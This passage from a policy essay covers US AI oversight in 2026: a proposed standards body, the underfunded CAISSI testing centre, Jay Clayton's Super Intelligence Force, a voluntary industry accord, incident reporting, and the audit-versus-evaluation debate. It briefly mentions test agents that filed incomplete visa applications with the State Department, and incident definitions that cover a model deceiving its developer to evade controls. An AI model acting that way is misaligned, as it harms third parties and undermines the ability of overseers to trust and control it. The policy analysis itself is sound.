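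Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected to starting with voluntary tests. TechCentral quotes him as saying that without penalties the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard". Hassabis could reply that nobody should have to pass a test until testers know it works. But he does not say who would decide when the tests were good enough. If the companies had much influence over that decision, the voluntary period could last for years.

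None of the three plans would necessarily prevent another order like the one in June. The R Street Institute, a free-market research group, called export controls "a standing policy tool" that the government could use against any company that became inconvenient. A standards body might give officials better evidence, but they could still act without it unless Congress limited their powers.

Legitimacy is another problem. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubt that other governments would accept standards from an American body funded by industry, or that the public would trust one that ignored jobs and privacy. Two of the three had both the technical and the government experience that someone designing a regulator would need. Nguyen had been chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi had been chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which contains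 CAISI.

### The government's testers

CAISI already did part of the work that the three men wanted a regulator to do, but it was small and unstable. The Commerce Department hired Collin Burns as its director in April 2026 and removed him within days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, temporarily took charge while keeping his existing job.

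Most people who can test advanced models have worked for one of the few companies that build them, so a government that excludes them all will have great difficulty finding a qualified director. It is reasonable to object to someone evaluating a recent employer, but the government could require such a person to sell any shares and stay out of decisions about that employer.

On 8 November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reported that the centre still had no permanent director. It had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because President Trump had told agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Its budget was about $10 million a year, one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It had stopped publishing its reports on models, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

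Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that political officials might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought closer contact with the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, but softened findings are much harder to detect when reports are unpublished. If the centre published its methods and results, an outside engineer could at least notice when its public conclusions did not match its tests.

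### A securities lawyer in charge

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has no budget and no statutory powers of its own. It is therefore an advisory group rather than a regulator, but its advice may determine the regulator's design.

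The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* notes that Clayton has no background in the technology industry. He was a Wall Street lawyer, then chairman of the SEC during Trump's first term, and later the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. A critic could reasonably ask how he will recognise a bad test or a misleading answer from an AI company. His colleagues only partly make up for this. Michael and Kupor have spent years in technology companies and venture capital, but all four leaders have law degrees, and none made his career as an AI researcher.

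The case for Clayton is that he has done similar work. As chairman of the SEC he supervised FINRA, the model for Hassabis's plan, so he has seen how an industry-funded regulator files its rules, handles appeals and treats the firms that pay for it. Simon thought a designer needs a store of such cases. Clayton also had to apply old laws to the new cryptocurrency business. His SEC was generally friendly to business but brought enforcement cases against crypto companies.

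Clayton ran an agency that Congress had created in 1934, with thousands of employees and decades of court decisions to guide him. Running an established regulator is different from designing a new one, though it is closer to that work than building a neural network is. His experience also does not help him judge which risks from AI are plausible or how long a proper test takes.

If he is writing the plan and engineers are advising him, his background suits his part of the work. The weakness is on the advisers' side, because the government's own testing centre has little money and no permanent director. Trump has asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks, which may help. He also gets advice from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI developers use. Huang is an engineer and can explain the technology well, but he has a great deal to lose if a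 regulator slows its development.

The force's instructions may matter more than its engineering or policy expertise. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that Trump had insisted on American leadership in AI, and that "the risk of not being first is high". Trump also asked the force to protect Americans. The Atomic Energy Commission faced the same conflict when it had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and hiring more physicists would not have removed it.

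### The accord and incident reports

Trump met AI executives at the White House five days before he named Clayton. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed a one-page accord, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, according to Stan. The Associated Press reported that the signatories agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of directors to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no deadlines or penalties, and in November the administration had still not said how it would check compliance.

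Clayton wants to make these promises firmer. According to MeriTalk (2026), he said in October that the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that companies were responsible if their AI systems broke into websites. One of his main aims is an incident-reporting system, which the force may recommend making compulsory. He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August.

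The visa case shows why an incident will be hard to define. Anthropic's framework would give companies 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers the theft of a model, catastrophic harm, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. Twenty unfinished visa forms probably meet none of these conditions. A definition broad enough to include them might also produce thousands of trivial reports. Khan mentions a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, officials had still not settled what counted as a reportable incident.

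An engineer could explain which small failures are early signs of larger ones. A lawyer or administrator would have to consider how companies respond to the reporting duty. Ferguson is already leading an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, so a company might hesitate to tell the force about a failure that he could use against it. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for aviation separate from the FAA, and the FAA usually waives the penalty for a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. The force could recommend a similar separation for minor AI failures, while keeping penalties for companies that hide serious ones.

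### Auditors and the states

The force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due on about 1 February 2027. By then several states will have their own rules. California's SB 53 is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amodei writes that Anthropic also helped to pass a similar law, SB 315, in Illinois. California and New York require developers of advanced models to publish their safety plans and test results. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company summary with the same title as Amodei's essay, Anthropic says it wants to go further and require companies to engage outside evaluators regularly.

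OpenAI wants a federal law requiring annual audits by an independent third party, which would be narrower than the evaluation Anthropic proposes. Khan points out that the auditor would check whether a company had followed its own safety plan. If the plan says that engineers will spend two days testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge, the company passes the audit if they did so, even if a competent test would take two months. An evaluator would ask whether two days were enough. Accountants and lawyers could do much of the auditor's work, but the evaluator would need to understand biology and AI.

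The two companies also disagree about the state laws. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the laws' main requirements nationally and then stop states from regulating the same risks. Anthropic would accept that limit on states only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposal, and would leave states free to regulate other matters, such as child safety. Khan warns that Congress could end the state rules with a single vote, whereas CAISSI would need years to develop its tests and hire people to run them. In the meantime, companies would have neither set of rules to follow.
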